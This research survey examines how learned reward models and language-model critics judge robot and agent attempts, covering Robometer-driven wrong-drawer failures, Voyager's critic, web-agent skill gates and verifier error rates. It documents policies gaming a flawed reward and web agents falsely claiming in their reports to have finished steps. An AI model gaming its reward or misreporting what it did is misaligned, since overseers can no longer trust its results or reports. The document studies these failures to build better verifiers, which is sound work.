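*CriticHack* tested this in a simulator, with an instruction to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeded if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. The researchers counted a wrong-drawer failure if the attempt fell short of that and the upper drawer had opened more than 20 mm further. They took both measurements from the simulator, so the reward model had no influence on them.

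The policy started with a success rate of 17.2% and a wrong-drawer rate of 14.1%. Each training run used 5,040 attempts. After each attempt, Robometer received eight frames and the instruction, and its estimated probability of success became the reward. Control runs instead used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. The table gives the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 starting arrangements.

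| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's signal | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise in the last row is within the margin of error. The other three rewards raised both outcomes in every run. Unlike the reward in the first row, the published recipe rewards estimated progress throughout the attempt and stops counting once Robometer's probability of success passes 0.6.

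In a second drawer layout, the researchers traced the extra wrong-drawer failures by comparing attempts from the same starting arrangements before and after training with Robometer. Of the attempts that had previously accomplished little, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 former successes became wrong-drawer failures. The policy had mostly learned to open a drawer instead of fumbling, but had not learned which drawer to open.

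The effect also appeared on a real robot arm with a matching cabinet, where the researchers ran the simulator-trained policies without further training for 120 trials per condition. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the Robometer-trained policies and 10.0% for those trained on the simulator's signal. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's signal. The wrong-drawer rate was 14.2 percentage points higher with Robometer than with the simulator's signal, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25.

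Someone who checked only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer was working.

### How an overall score hid the problem

A common measure of a reward model is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer scored 0.850 on the original policy's attempts, which looks good.

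But 352 of the 424 failures were ordinary ones in which neither drawer opened far. Against those, the AUROC was .914. Against the 72 wrong-drawer failures it was .539, barely better than guessing. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of failure was:

0.17 × .539 + 0.83 × .914 = .850

Easy failures therefore dominated the overall AUROC. On the second layout, with attempts from the original and trained policies pooled, Robometer's overall AUROC was .813, even though it tended to rank wrong-drawer failures above successes (AUROC .372). Of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, 13 had opened the wrong drawer.

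The researchers then rescored the same videos with a different instruction. When the instruction named the top drawer, attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one (.747 against .602). An unrelated instruction, "pick up the cup", brought all the scores close to zero. So Robometer's scores reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named.

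Its training data may explain this. Recordings of two different tasks usually differ in many ways, so a model can tell them apart without learning which of two similar objects an instruction refers to. *CriticHack* recommends adding negative examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

### Why the wrong outcome grows

Wrong-drawer failures grew even though their average score was slightly below that of successes. To see why, suppose training maximises the average reward while a penalty keeps the policy close to where it started. Let π₀(τ) be the original probability of an attempt τ, r(τ) its score, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then looks for the probabilities π(τ) that maximise

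Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log(π(τ) / π₀(τ))

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(τ) to a common constant gives

π(τ) = π₀(τ) × exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z makes the total equal 1. Every attempt keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that increases with its score.

Write k for 1/β, so that a small k means weak optimization. For small k, exp(kr) is approximately 1 + kr. Now group the attempts by outcome. If an outcome had original probability p₀ and mean score m_c, and the mean over all attempts is m, then its new probability is approximately

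p₀ × (1 + k·m_c) / (1 + k·m) ≈ p₀ × (1 + k(m_c − m))

The outcome becomes more common if its score, m_c, is greater than m, the average score of the attempts it can replace, even if successful attempts score higher.

On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures had a mean score of .61, successes .64, and all attempts together .32. Those figures imply a mean of about .18 for ordinary failures. With k = 0.5, the shares change as follows:

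- Wrong-drawer failures: 14.1% × (1 + 0.5 × 0.29) = 16.1%
- Successes: 17.2% × (1 + 0.5 × 0.32) = 20.0%
- Ordinary failures: 68.7% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.14) = 63.9%

The two higher-scoring outcomes become more common, and the third becomes rarer. If the reward were 1 for success and 0 for everything else, wrong-drawer failures would have a mean reward of 0, below the overall mean of .17, so they would become rarer.

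The formula only redistributes probability among the policy's existing behaviours, whereas real training also creates new ones. The full exponential version, matched to the increase in reward, predicted a 7.2-point rise in wrong-drawer failures. The measured rise across all eight Robometer runs was 10.2 points.

Strong optimization can be worse, because the exponential then gives most of its weight to the highest scores. *CriticHack* shows this with a simpler policy that learns only to choose among 24 fixed patterns of random noise, each producing a different robot movement. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from .30 to .79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Training the same policy on the simulator's signal produced 54 successes. Wrong-object failures increased in 11 of the 20 runs with this simpler setup, which covered both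 tasks and two reward models.

### Predicting the effect before training

A stacking task tested whether the rule could predict results in advance. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy of nearly the same red nearby. The original policy chose a cube mostly by its position. Robometer was also biased by position and gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from the second position, whether it was the target or the decoy.

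Here a decoy stack mainly replaces a correct one, because the policy favours one position or the other, so decoy stacks should be compared with correct stacks rather than with all attempts. When the decoy stood in the second position, decoy stacks scored .67 on average and correct ones .55, so the researchers predicted that decoy stacks would increase. They rose from 20% of attempts to 69%. Training on the simulator's signal eliminated them.

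The researchers then swapped the cubes. Decoy stacks now scored .52, above the overall mean of .34 but below the .73 for correct stacks. The decoy stacks disappeared, and success rose to 88%. In a third arrangement, which mixed near-red and blue decoys, the researchers again correctly predicted no increase in decoy stacks. Comparing decoy stacks with the overall mean would have wrongly predicted an increase in the swapped arrangement, so the check depends on knowing which outcomes compete.

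The check involves running the policy before training, labeling each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scoring all the attempts with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably produce more of them. The check took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. Its predictions were correct in all nine main training studies, and the researchers had made seven of the predictions beforehand.

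A simulator can supply the labels automatically, or a person can add them by watching the videos. On recordings of the real robot before training, wrong-drawer failures averaged .59, compared with .10 for all attempts, so the check would have given the same warning. But someone has to think of the category in advance. Nine correct answers on two tasks, both about choosing between similar objects, don't show that it would work for failures nobody had thought to label.

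### Repairing the reward

Wrong-drawer failures increased steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point, so a shorter training run produces fewer of them but also less improvement. Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction made the ranking worse.

A small classifier trained on labelled attempts did work, raising success on the second layout by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-drawer failures. Most of its 384 labelled examples came from policies the researchers trained during development, so it learned from the policies' own mistakes, as VICE and active queries do.

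The other successful repair needs a simulator but no outcome labels. After each attempt, the researchers restored the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames, moved every object not named in the instruction back to its original place, and rendered the frames again. Robometer then scored the altered video. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, that drawer now appeared untouched, so opening it added nothing to the score.

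This lowered the mean score of wrong-drawer failures from .61 to .19, below the new overall mean of .27. Training on the altered videos raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, the latter within the margin of error. In the stacking arrangement where 69% of trials had ended in decoy stacks, the decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the ordinary Robometer policies.

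Two controls showed that moving the objects back was the important part. Re-rendering the video without moving anything still increased wrong-object failures. Giving no reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm cut successes to 25 out of 512, because 85 of the original 88 successes had involved nudging another drawer.

The repair requires the position of every object, the ability to move objects and re-render the scene, and a list of the objects named in the instruction. A simulator with all this can often check directly whether the task succeeded, as it could here. The method is therefore most useful when success is easy to recognise but hard to check with code. It also can't correct errors about the named object itself, such as a peg that stops just short of its hole.

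### Would a stronger detector avoid this?

More accurate judges than Robometer and RoboReward are available. In Chen's comparison, Robometer scored 59.8% on unseen laboratories and robots, while the GPT-6 models scored 78% to 79%. In FailBench, the examples Navasardyan and colleagues inspected suggested that general models usually notice when a robot handles the wrong object. On a set where half the failures were of that kind, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.79 and RoboReward-8B 0.52. A stronger model might well give the wrong drawer a low score, in which case the rule predicts that training would not favour that drawer.

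But the same rule applies to whatever a stronger model still gets wrong. Current general models probably still misjudge contact failures, such as a gripper closed beside an object or a part not fully inserted. These look like near-successes and would score well above an attempt that never reached the object. Nobody has yet run the drawer experiment with the strongest general models as the reward, so we don't know how resistant they are to optimization.

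### Testing an admission gate

Attempts that reach an admission gate have often already been selected to some degree, either because the policy was trained on the same detector or because the agent retried until an attempt passed.

In the drawer experiments, the researchers applied Robometer's success test, a probability above 0.6, to 4,464 attempts from the simpler policy. The test passed 73% of the successes, 89% of the wrong-drawer failures and 1.6% of the other failures. If each passing attempt had become a stored skill, about 41% of the library would have been faulty, almost entirely because of wrong-drawer failures. An evaluation without wrong-drawer failures would have put the false positive rate at 1.6%.

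A gate should therefore be tested on failures from the agent that will use it, including the most convincing ones. A few hundred labelled attempts would be enough for a first estimate, as long as results are given separately for each kind of failure. The test also needs repeating as the agent learns. In the main drawer experiment, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer attempts from 17% to 34% of all failures. If the pass rates above also held for the trained policy, the gate's false positive rate would rise from about 17% to about 32%.

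## How does a language-model critic decide that a skill is worth keeping?

Voyager is an agent that sets its own tasks in Minecraft, a game in which players gather raw materials and turn them into tools. Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agent had succeeded, so that nobody would have to write a success check for every task. This critic needs only a prompt, so it can judge tasks that its developers never anticipated.

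### One task in Voyager, step by step

Voyager prompts GPT-4 separately to propose tasks, write programs and judge the results.

The first GPT-4 instance proposes a task, such as crafting a stone shovel, after reading a description of the agent's inventory, surroundings and health, and lists of the tasks the agent has completed and failed. Its prompt includes an instruction to avoid tasks that nobody could verify from the player's status, such as placing four torches, which someone would have to check on the screen. The prompt also rules out all placing, building, planting and trading tasks, so the critic's ability to check tasks limits what the agent tries to learn.

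The second instance writes a JavaScript function that controls the game character, using programs from the library where they help. The game runs the function and returns progress messages, for instance that the agent needs two more sticks to make the shovel, and error reports that show where the code broke. On another task, GPT-4 learned from an error that Minecraft has no acacia axe and rewrote its program to make a wooden one.

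The third instance is the critic, which judges whether the agent has accomplished the task. If it hasn't, the program writer gets the critique, the messages and the errors, and tries again. After four failed rounds, Voyager records the task as failed and requests a new one, though it may return to the failed one later. If the critic approves, a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, writes a short description of the program, and Voyager files the program under that description so that later searches can find it.

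### The critic's prompt

The critic receives the task, some general advice about how to do it, and a text report of the agent's state after the program runs. The report covers the surrounding terrain and blocks, the time, the agent's health, hunger, position, equipment and inventory, and the contents of any known chests. The critic doesn't receive the program, the game's messages or the errors.

The critic returns its reasoning, a true-or-false verdict, and a critique that suggests how to complete the task if the attempt failed. Its prompt includes seven worked examples.

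| Task | Reported state | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mine 3 wood logs | 2 oak logs and 2 spruce logs | Success |
| Craft a wooden pickaxe | Crafting table, planks and sticks, but no pickaxe | Failure |
| Mine 5 iron ore | 5 raw iron | Success |
| Plant 1 wheat seed | Farmland and wheat nearby | Success |
| Kill 1 zombie | 1 piece of rotten flesh | Success |
| Eat something | Hunger bar full | Success |
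| Put useless items in a chest | 28 inventory slots still occupied | Failure |

Several of these verdicts depend on knowing the game. Mining iron ore yields an item called raw iron, so a program that searched the inventory for "iron ore" would reject a successful attempt. Zombies drop rotten flesh, so the flesh is evidence of a kill. GPT-4 already has much of this knowledge, and the examples supply some more.

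The game handles the hardest part of detection by giving Voyager's critic an accurate list of what the agent owns. A robot's success detector has to work out from pixels whether a peg is in its hole. Voyager's success is therefore only weak evidence that a language model could judge attempts without such a signal from the environment. The version of GPT-4 that Voyager used could not take in images, so when Wang and colleagues had the agent build a house and a portal, a person looked at the structures and acted as the critic.

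Wang and colleagues describe Voyager's check as a prompted GPT-4 and explicitly contrast it with hand-coded success checks. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* mistakenly lists it as a unit test, which is code that runs a program and compares the result with a fixed expectation.

### Success without a sound program

Even an accurate inventory doesn't show that the program caused the success, because the critic receives only the final state. The rotten flesh could have come from a zombie the agent killed an hour earlier, and the hunger bar could be full because the agent was never hungry.

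Progress can also carry over from one round to the next, since the published algorithm doesn't reset the game between rounds. Suppose the task is to mine three logs, and the first program mines two and then crashes. The second program mines one log and stops. The inventory now contains three logs, so the critic correctly approves the task, but Voyager then stores the second program as its skill for mining three logs, even though that program mines only one.

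The program writer's instructions guard against this to some extent by calling for reusable functions that make no strong assumptions about the inventory and check for the items they need. However, the critic can't check whether a program follows those instructions, because it isn't given the code. Wang and colleagues don't report how often such cases occurred, if at all. Giving the critic the inventory from before the program ran would probably catch many of them, and testing the program again from an empty inventory would catch more.

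### What removing the critic showed

Wang and colleagues removed Voyager's components one at a time and counted how many different items the agent discovered. The full system found 63 items in 160 rounds of prompting. Removing the critic cut discoveries by 73%, and they concluded that the critic was the most important of Voyager's three kinds of feedback.

This is good evidence that the critic helps the agent explore, but much weaker evidence that it works as an admission gate, because the critic also decides when to move on to the next task. Without it, Voyager spent all four rounds on every task, including tasks it had finished in the first. At that rate, 160 rounds cover only 40 tasks, whereas an agent that always succeeded on its first try could attempt 160. Removing the critic also deprived the program writer of its advice. The experiment can't separate these effects from the effect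 of letting bad programs into the library.

Another of the paper's experiments suggests that the gate may explain only a small part of the drop. When Wang and colleagues removed the whole skill library but kept the critic, the agent made its first stone tool after 9 rounds on average, compared with 11 for the full system. The library mattered more later on. The agent took 29 rounds to make iron tools without it and 21 with it, and only the full system made a diamond tool, in one of three trials. If removing the library makes so little difference early on, its quality can't matter much then either, unless faulty programs mislead the agent, which this experiment doesn't rule out.

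The experiment also didn't measure how many of the stored programs were faulty, and Wang and colleagues don't report checking this separately. They did test retrieval, and the right skill was among the top five results 96.5% of the time in 309 searches. The only specific critic error they mention is a false negative, in which the critic failed to recognise spider string as proof that the agent had beaten a spider.

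This doesn't show that false positives were rare, because they are harder to notice than false negatives. After a false negative, the agent keeps retrying a task it has already done, whereas after a false positive it moves on and the log looks the same as if the task had succeeded.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the library was sound enough to be useful. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and averaged 26 to 36. The stored skills clearly helped overall, but a library can help even if a fair number of its programs are faulty.

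A critic also needs a task with a recognisable end. Wang and colleagues gave the same critic to Reflexion, an earlier agent that writes notes on its mistakes. Reflexion's only task was to explore and collect as many items as possible, and it found five items in each of three trials. AutoGPT, which broke the same goal into smaller ones and counted each as done if the code ran without an error, found between 11 and 25. The two agents differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that AutoGPT's crude test was better. But it is hard to tell when an agent has collected "as many as possible", so the critic probably had little basis for judging success.

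### Judging a single attempt on a website

Agents that use websites have no inventory to check. Researchers often test them on WebArena, a set of 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as an online shop, a forum and a map service. WebArena includes programs that score attempts, but the agents below don't learn from those scores. They judge for themselves which attempts succeeded, and researchers use the scores only to measure the final results.

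*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest kind of gate. After each task, a prompted language model labels the attempt a success or a failure. If it is labeled a success, the agent's model turns it into one or more written workflows, replacing details with placeholders so that a search for dry cat food becomes a search for any product. The workflows go straight into the agent's memory, and later ones can build on them. For example, after learning to find a place by its name, the agent used those steps in a workflow for finding a place's zip code.

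Here the critic judges one attempt, and nothing tests the workflow derived from it. A faulty skill can therefore enter the library if the critic approves a failed attempt, or if the model makes a mistake when it generalises from a successful one.

An agent with these workflows still completed 35.5% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier system that used no human-written workflows. But Wang, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's self-judged attempts are not always correct and can produce workflows that make it worse. On a second benchmark, Mind2Web, they compared self-judged workflows with workflows derived from human-annotated examples. On familiar websites, the agent got 43.6% of steps right with the self-judged workflows and 45.1% with the annotated ones. On unfamiliar kinds of website, it did better with the self-judged workflows, getting 35.5% of steps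 right compared with 32.6%, apparently because the annotated examples, though correct, came from the wrong kinds of site.

### Running the task again with the new skill

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) added a second test in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*. Their system, Agent Skill Induction, represents skills as Python functions, so it can run them before deciding whether to keep them.

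The process starts with a critic much like the previous one, which receives the user's request, the agent's actions, the final state of the web page and the agent's reply, then returns its reasoning and a verdict of "success" or "failure". The prompt includes instructions to be strict and to consider whether the agent did enough to justify its answer. For example, if the user wanted the most-searched items in a shop and the agent never sorted the list by number of searches, the attempt has probably failed, even if the reply looks plausible.

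In one example, an agent on a shop's administration site had to look up customer reviews containing the word "satisfied". It opened the marketing menu and then the list of reviews, searched for the word and sent the user the correct answer, 2. After the critic approved the attempt, the model wrote two functions, one for opening the reviews and one for searching them. It then rewrote the attempt to use these functions instead of the individual clicks.

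Running the rewritten attempt in full would prove very little, because its last step sends the answer "2" whether or not the functions work. The system therefore deletes every ordinary action after the last call to a new function, runs what is left, and has the agent finish the task from there. The agent then has to find the answer again to send the right one.

The system admits the functions if the new attempt meets three conditions:

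- The critic judges that it accomplished the task.
- It called at least one of the new functions.
- Every call to a new function changed the web page.

The system stores only the functions that the agent called. It judges a rerun of the original task, using a language model to decide whether the rerun succeeded and simple rules to check that the agent used the new skill.

Agent Skill Induction's verification step was much more selective. On the shopping site, the critics approved fairly similar numbers of attempts, 70 for Agent Workflow Memory and 58 for Agent Skill Induction. But Agent Workflow Memory added skills on 31.4% of its turns, while Agent Skill Induction's programs passed verification on only 15.6%.

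The stricter gate seems to have improved the library. When Wang, Gandhi and colleagues converted the verified functions into text and put them in the agent's memory, the agent completed 39.0% of the shopping tasks, compared with 32.6% for unverified text. Their main results give 34.8% for unverified workflows on the same site, which would reduce the gain from 6.4 points to 4.2. WebArena's own programs scored these tasks, so the scores don't depend on the critic's judgment. However, only the verified skills began as programs, so the rerun may not account for the whole gain.

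A rerun is good at detecting functions that don't work, but less good at detecting a misunderstanding of the task, because the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acts as agent, critic and skill writer. If the model misreads a page in the same way both times, the second verdict will be wrong for the same reason as the first. An unhelpful function that opens the wrong page can also pass, because the page has changed and the agent may still be able to navigate back and complete the task with ordinary clicks. The rerun also uses the original request, so it doesn't test whether the function works with other inputs.

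### Testing skills before anyone needs them

In *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025), an agent explores a website before it has any user tasks. A language model proposes a short task to practise, such as identifying a pill on a medical site from its colour and markings. The agent attempts it, and another prompted model judges the attempt from the list of actions, the screenshots, and feedback such as code results and visible changes to the site. The judge's prompt is a few sentences long and, unlike the one in Agent Skill Induction, doesn't define success for different kinds of task.

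After a successful attempt, the model writes a Python function, and an automatic scan looks for common coding mistakes. The system then tests the function on the site. If the function needs inputs, a language model generates them, so the test can cover cases that the original attempt did not. The system fixes any problems using feedback from the site and the judging model. Zheng and colleagues call this a unit test, but it has no predefined correct answer. If a function returns the wrong pill without causing an error, the judging model has to detect the mistake.

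With the finished library, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 29.8% of WebArena tasks, up from 22.6%. On 57 tasks on live websites, where the researchers checked the results by hand, average success across the sites rose from 40.2% to 56.2%. Both results compare the agent with and without the library, so they don't show how much the testing stage contributed.

### Checking the code without a critic

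Chen, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCraft*, replaced the critic with fixed rules. Their benchmark has 126 tasks that involve doing the same thing for several items, such as collecting facts about three breeds of cat from an online database. The agent works out a sequence of tool calls, turns it into a Python skill and runs it on the remaining items. The verifier has three stages:

1. It checks the syntax when the agent tries to save a skill, and rejects code that Python can't read.
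2. If the skill fails when it runs, the verifier returns the error and the inputs that caused it, so that the agent can make repairs.
3. If the skill runs, the verifier inspects the output. It rejects the skill if, for example, more than half of the fields contain "Unknown", "None" or 0.

The third stage catches silent failures, where a skill runs without an error but returns almost nothing. Unlike the critics above, this verifier judges the written skill and its output, not whether the agent accomplished the task. The rules take little compute and give consistent results, and an agent's arguments can't change those results. But they only check that an answer is present, not that it is correct, so a skill that returned a complete profile of the wrong breed would pass. A correct skill could also fail if most of the true values happened to be zero.

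A skill can also pass with a few gaps that cause trouble later. Chen and colleagues describe a skill for looking up dog breeds that returned an empty temperament field for some rare breeds. Another skill crashed when it tried to split that field into a list. One empty field is well below the 50% limit, so this rule would not have caught the problem. Across the eight models that Chen and colleagues tested, those whose skills ran successfully more often also completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.65, so running without errors is a useful but far from complete sign of quality.

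Reruns and live tests both require the agent to return to a suitable starting point. *Lifting Traces to Logic* (2026) argues that this is often infeasible on websites and in physical settings. Its method instead runs the skill's logic on the recorded states from an expert's attempt and checks that it produces the expert's actions. This avoids recreating the environment, but it relies on the expert's attempt being good.

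A more direct alternative is to write a program for each task that checks the final state of the environment. *SoK* (2026), an overview of skills for language-model agents, prefers such checks to human grading because they scale better, and cites a benchmark that has one for each of its 86 tasks. This works well when people choose the tasks in advance. Voyager and SkillWeaver generate their own tasks, so a language model would have to define success for each one.

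## How often does a language-model critic pass a failed attempt, and do retries make it worse?

Wang and colleagues did not measure how many faulty programs Voyager's critic let into its library. The paper on OpenSkill, a newer system, compares OpenSkill's verdicts with the results of tests hidden from the system.

### OpenSkill's verifier and the hidden tests

In *OPENSKILL* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes skills for a task without access to the tests that will later score them. The agent searches the web and software documentation, writes one to four skills, and attempts the task. A separate session of the language model then acts as the verifier. It reads the task and the agent's output files, but not the agent's code or reasoning, and writes up to 60 tests. It works out the expected answers itself or takes them from outside sources, such as the published row count of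 a well-known dataset. If a test fails, the agent gets a report and revises its skills, up to three times.

This verifier is part critic and part environment signal, because a program runs the tests but a language model decides what they check.

OpenSkill keeps the last version of the skills even if they never pass, so the researchers could compare the verifier's verdict with the hidden tests on all 84 tasks in the SkillsBench benchmark.

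| | Succeeded on hidden tests | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier passed | 33 | 25 |
| Verifier rejected | 8 | 18 |

Most of the 33 disagreements were false positives. The verifier passed 25 of the 43 failures, a false positive rate of 58%, and rejected 8 of the 41 successes, a false negative rate of 20%. The skills worked on 49% of all tasks and on 57% of the tasks where the verifier passed them.

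Yan and colleagues conclude that the verifier's tests track the true outcomes closely enough to control skill generation on their own. The association is statistically significant (p = 0.035) but weak, and a verifier that passes more than half of all failures hardly improves the library. Some of the disagreement between the verifier and the hidden tests may be chance, because the hidden tests scored new attempts made with the finished skills, not the attempt the verifier had checked. The disagreement still matters, though, because a library needs skills that work on new attempts.

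The researchers sorted the 25 false positives by cause:

- In 12 cases the output was nearly right. Its average accuracy on the hidden tests was 81%, but a task earned nothing unless every test passed.
- In 11 cases the output was partly right, with an average accuracy of 52%. A typical example was a correctly formatted file containing wrong numbers.
- In two cases the output was entirely wrong. One task involved searching for similar chemicals and the other translating code, and the verifier didn't know enough to write useful tests.

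All-or-nothing scoring makes the verifier look worse, but even if the 12 near misses counted as successes, it would have passed 13 of the remaining 31 failures (42%).

Five of the eight false negatives happened because the verifier's tests broke down completely, mostly on unusual tasks such as patching security flaws. In the other three, the skills failed one or two tests that were too strict.

On a sample of 15 tasks, the verifier's tests covered 120 of the 135 things that the hidden tests checked. Such coverage is weak evidence about the false positive rate, because a test can cover the right thing too loosely, for example by checking that a number is present without checking its value.

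### Judges of web and computer-use agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language-model judges using 1,302 recorded attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks, each labelled by experts. No judge's precision exceeded 70%, so at least three in ten of the attempts each judge passed were failures.

Based on the published WebArena figures, a judge using GPT-4o passed about 45 of 191 failed attempts (24%) and rejected about 13 of 119 successful ones (11%).

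The programs that officially score these benchmarks make the opposite mistake and reject many successful attempts. Their precision was 83.8%, but they recognised only 55.9% of the successes. One program rejected a full sentence naming the correct national park because it accepted only the park's name. Some language models are just as strict. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) tested a judge using o4-mini, a reasoning model, on the same benchmark and found 82.0% precision, but the judge recognised only 47.8% of the successes.

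A stronger model may therefore pass fewer failed attempts partly because it is stricter with all attempts. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested this with the judge from WebVoyager, a web-agent benchmark unrelated to Minecraft. On 140 attempts, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.2 cut the judge's false positive rate from 45% to 10% but raised its false negative rate from 24% to 44%. On another 106 attempts, false positives fell from 60% to 28% and false negatives rose from 12% to 18%.

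The researchers' own judge, the Universal Verifier, gained more from its design. It writes a list of criteria from the task before it reads the attempt, then checks all the screenshots for evidence on each one. On the 106 attempts, it passed 8% of the failures and rejected 31% of the successes. It passed only 1% of the failures among the other 140, but the researchers had used those attempts to develop it, so 8% is the better estimate.

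A better judge can reduce one type of error without increasing the other. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained a judge that scores each attempt, so users can set the passing score. On AgentRewardBench, it recognised 70% of successes, compared with 54% for a rival judge at the same false positive rate.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 27 judges on 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labeled each attempt, and disagreements went to senior reviewers. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 11% of the failures and rejected 9% of the successes. GPT-4o passed 31% of the failures, and the small open model Qwen3-VL-30B passed 54%. Across all the judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and the most common error by far was accepting an unfinished task.

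The study also includes a harder set of 284 attempts, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. On these, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 30% of the failures and GPT-4o passed 83%. The study dates from July 2026, and stronger judges are now available, so current error rates are probably lower.

The table below compares several of these judges by the share of a library that would be faulty if half of the candidates were sound and the judge alone decided which to admit.

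| Judge | Failures passed | Successes rejected | Faulty share of library |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSkill's verifier | 58% | 20% | 42% |
| GPT-4o on WebArena | 24% | 11% | 21% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o, 106 attempts | 60% | 12% | 41% |
| WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2, 106 attempts | 28% | 18% | 25% |
| Universal Verifier, 106 attempts | 8% | 31% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, all OSReward attempts | 11% | 9% | 11% |
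| Claude Opus 4.8, hard OSReward attempts | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The tasks and agents differ from row to row, so small differences mean little. The Universal Verifier rejects far more successful attempts than Claude Opus 4.8 does on the full OSReward set, but the resulting skill libraries would be about equally sound.

The human labels behind these rates also contain errors, many of them probably missed failures. Annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure, after Rosset's team showed them the Universal Verifier's reasoning. The team also reviewed 30 AgentRewardBench attempts that experts had labelled successful and judged eight to be failures under its own, stricter guidelines. The actual false positive rates may therefore be somewhat higher than published.

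### Why critics miss mistakes

One reason a critic passes failed attempts is that it often relies on the agent's account of what happened. In an example from Lù and colleagues, an agent tried several times to filter a list by an ID number and failed, then wrote that it had applied the filter. The critic repeated the claim and passed the attempt. Another agent had to open the item in the second row and second column of a page. It opened one from the first row but described it as the right item, and a critic without access to the screenshot agreed.

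Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested how much judges' verdicts depend on the agent's text. The judges normally received the last five screenshots, the agent's reasoning and a record of its actions. Removing the text changed 22.7% of verdicts. Changing the number or choice of screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than the 6% to 9% that changed when the same judge ran again on the same input with some randomness.

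This shows that judges depend heavily on the text, but not that the text mainly misleads them. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so it must contain a lot of useful information. Removing only the reasoning and keeping the actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. A critic could therefore do without most of the agent's commentary while losing little accuracy, as long as it still had the record of actions.

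It also seems to help if the critic describes success before it reads the attempt. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that vision-language models tend to approve whatever an agent did. When they had the model first describe the behaviour it would expect and then compare the attempt with that description, failure detection improved by 25 percentage points.

However, OpenSkill's verifier passed 58% of failures even though it never reads the agent's reasoning. A critic probably also passes failures because it has the same gaps in knowledge as the agent. If the agent gets a chemical formula wrong, a critic using the same model will probably miss the error.

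Using a different model helps less than one might expect, because models tend to make the same errors. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted a wrong answer about half the time. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges, whereas about 15% would have if the judges had made their errors independently. Judges of computer use also tend to fail on the same attempts. In OSReward, a majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. On 99% of the attempts, at least one judge in the pool was right, but a vote could not identify which one.

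*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, likewise describes mixed panels as partly independent. How much a panel helps also depends on the subject. Iyengar found that taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict made almost no difference on the mathematics problems. On a set of difficult science questions, the majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and slightly more right ones.

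A third explanation is that language models favour their own work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. But part of that preference may come from how researchers measured it. A model that gets a question wrong is often unsure which of two answers is better, and this uncertainty can be mistaken for self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. Uncertainty explained 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and half of the results that had shown self-preference were no longer statistically significant.

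The WebArena figures also suggest that self-preference is not the main problem. The GPT-4o judge overestimated the success rate by 8 percentage points for an agent using GPT-4o, but by 19 points for an agent using Qwen2.5-VL.

A related effect matters more for an agent that checks its own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that a model may judge the same action differently when it appears to be the model's own. The effect was largest for incorrect code and harmful computer actions. An easy precaution is to run the critic in a separate session that does not present the attempt as its own, but this does not supply knowledge the critic lacks.

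### Retrying until the critic approves

If an agent retries until its critic approves, it is selecting attempts by the critic's verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. This is true even if the agent never trains on the verdict.

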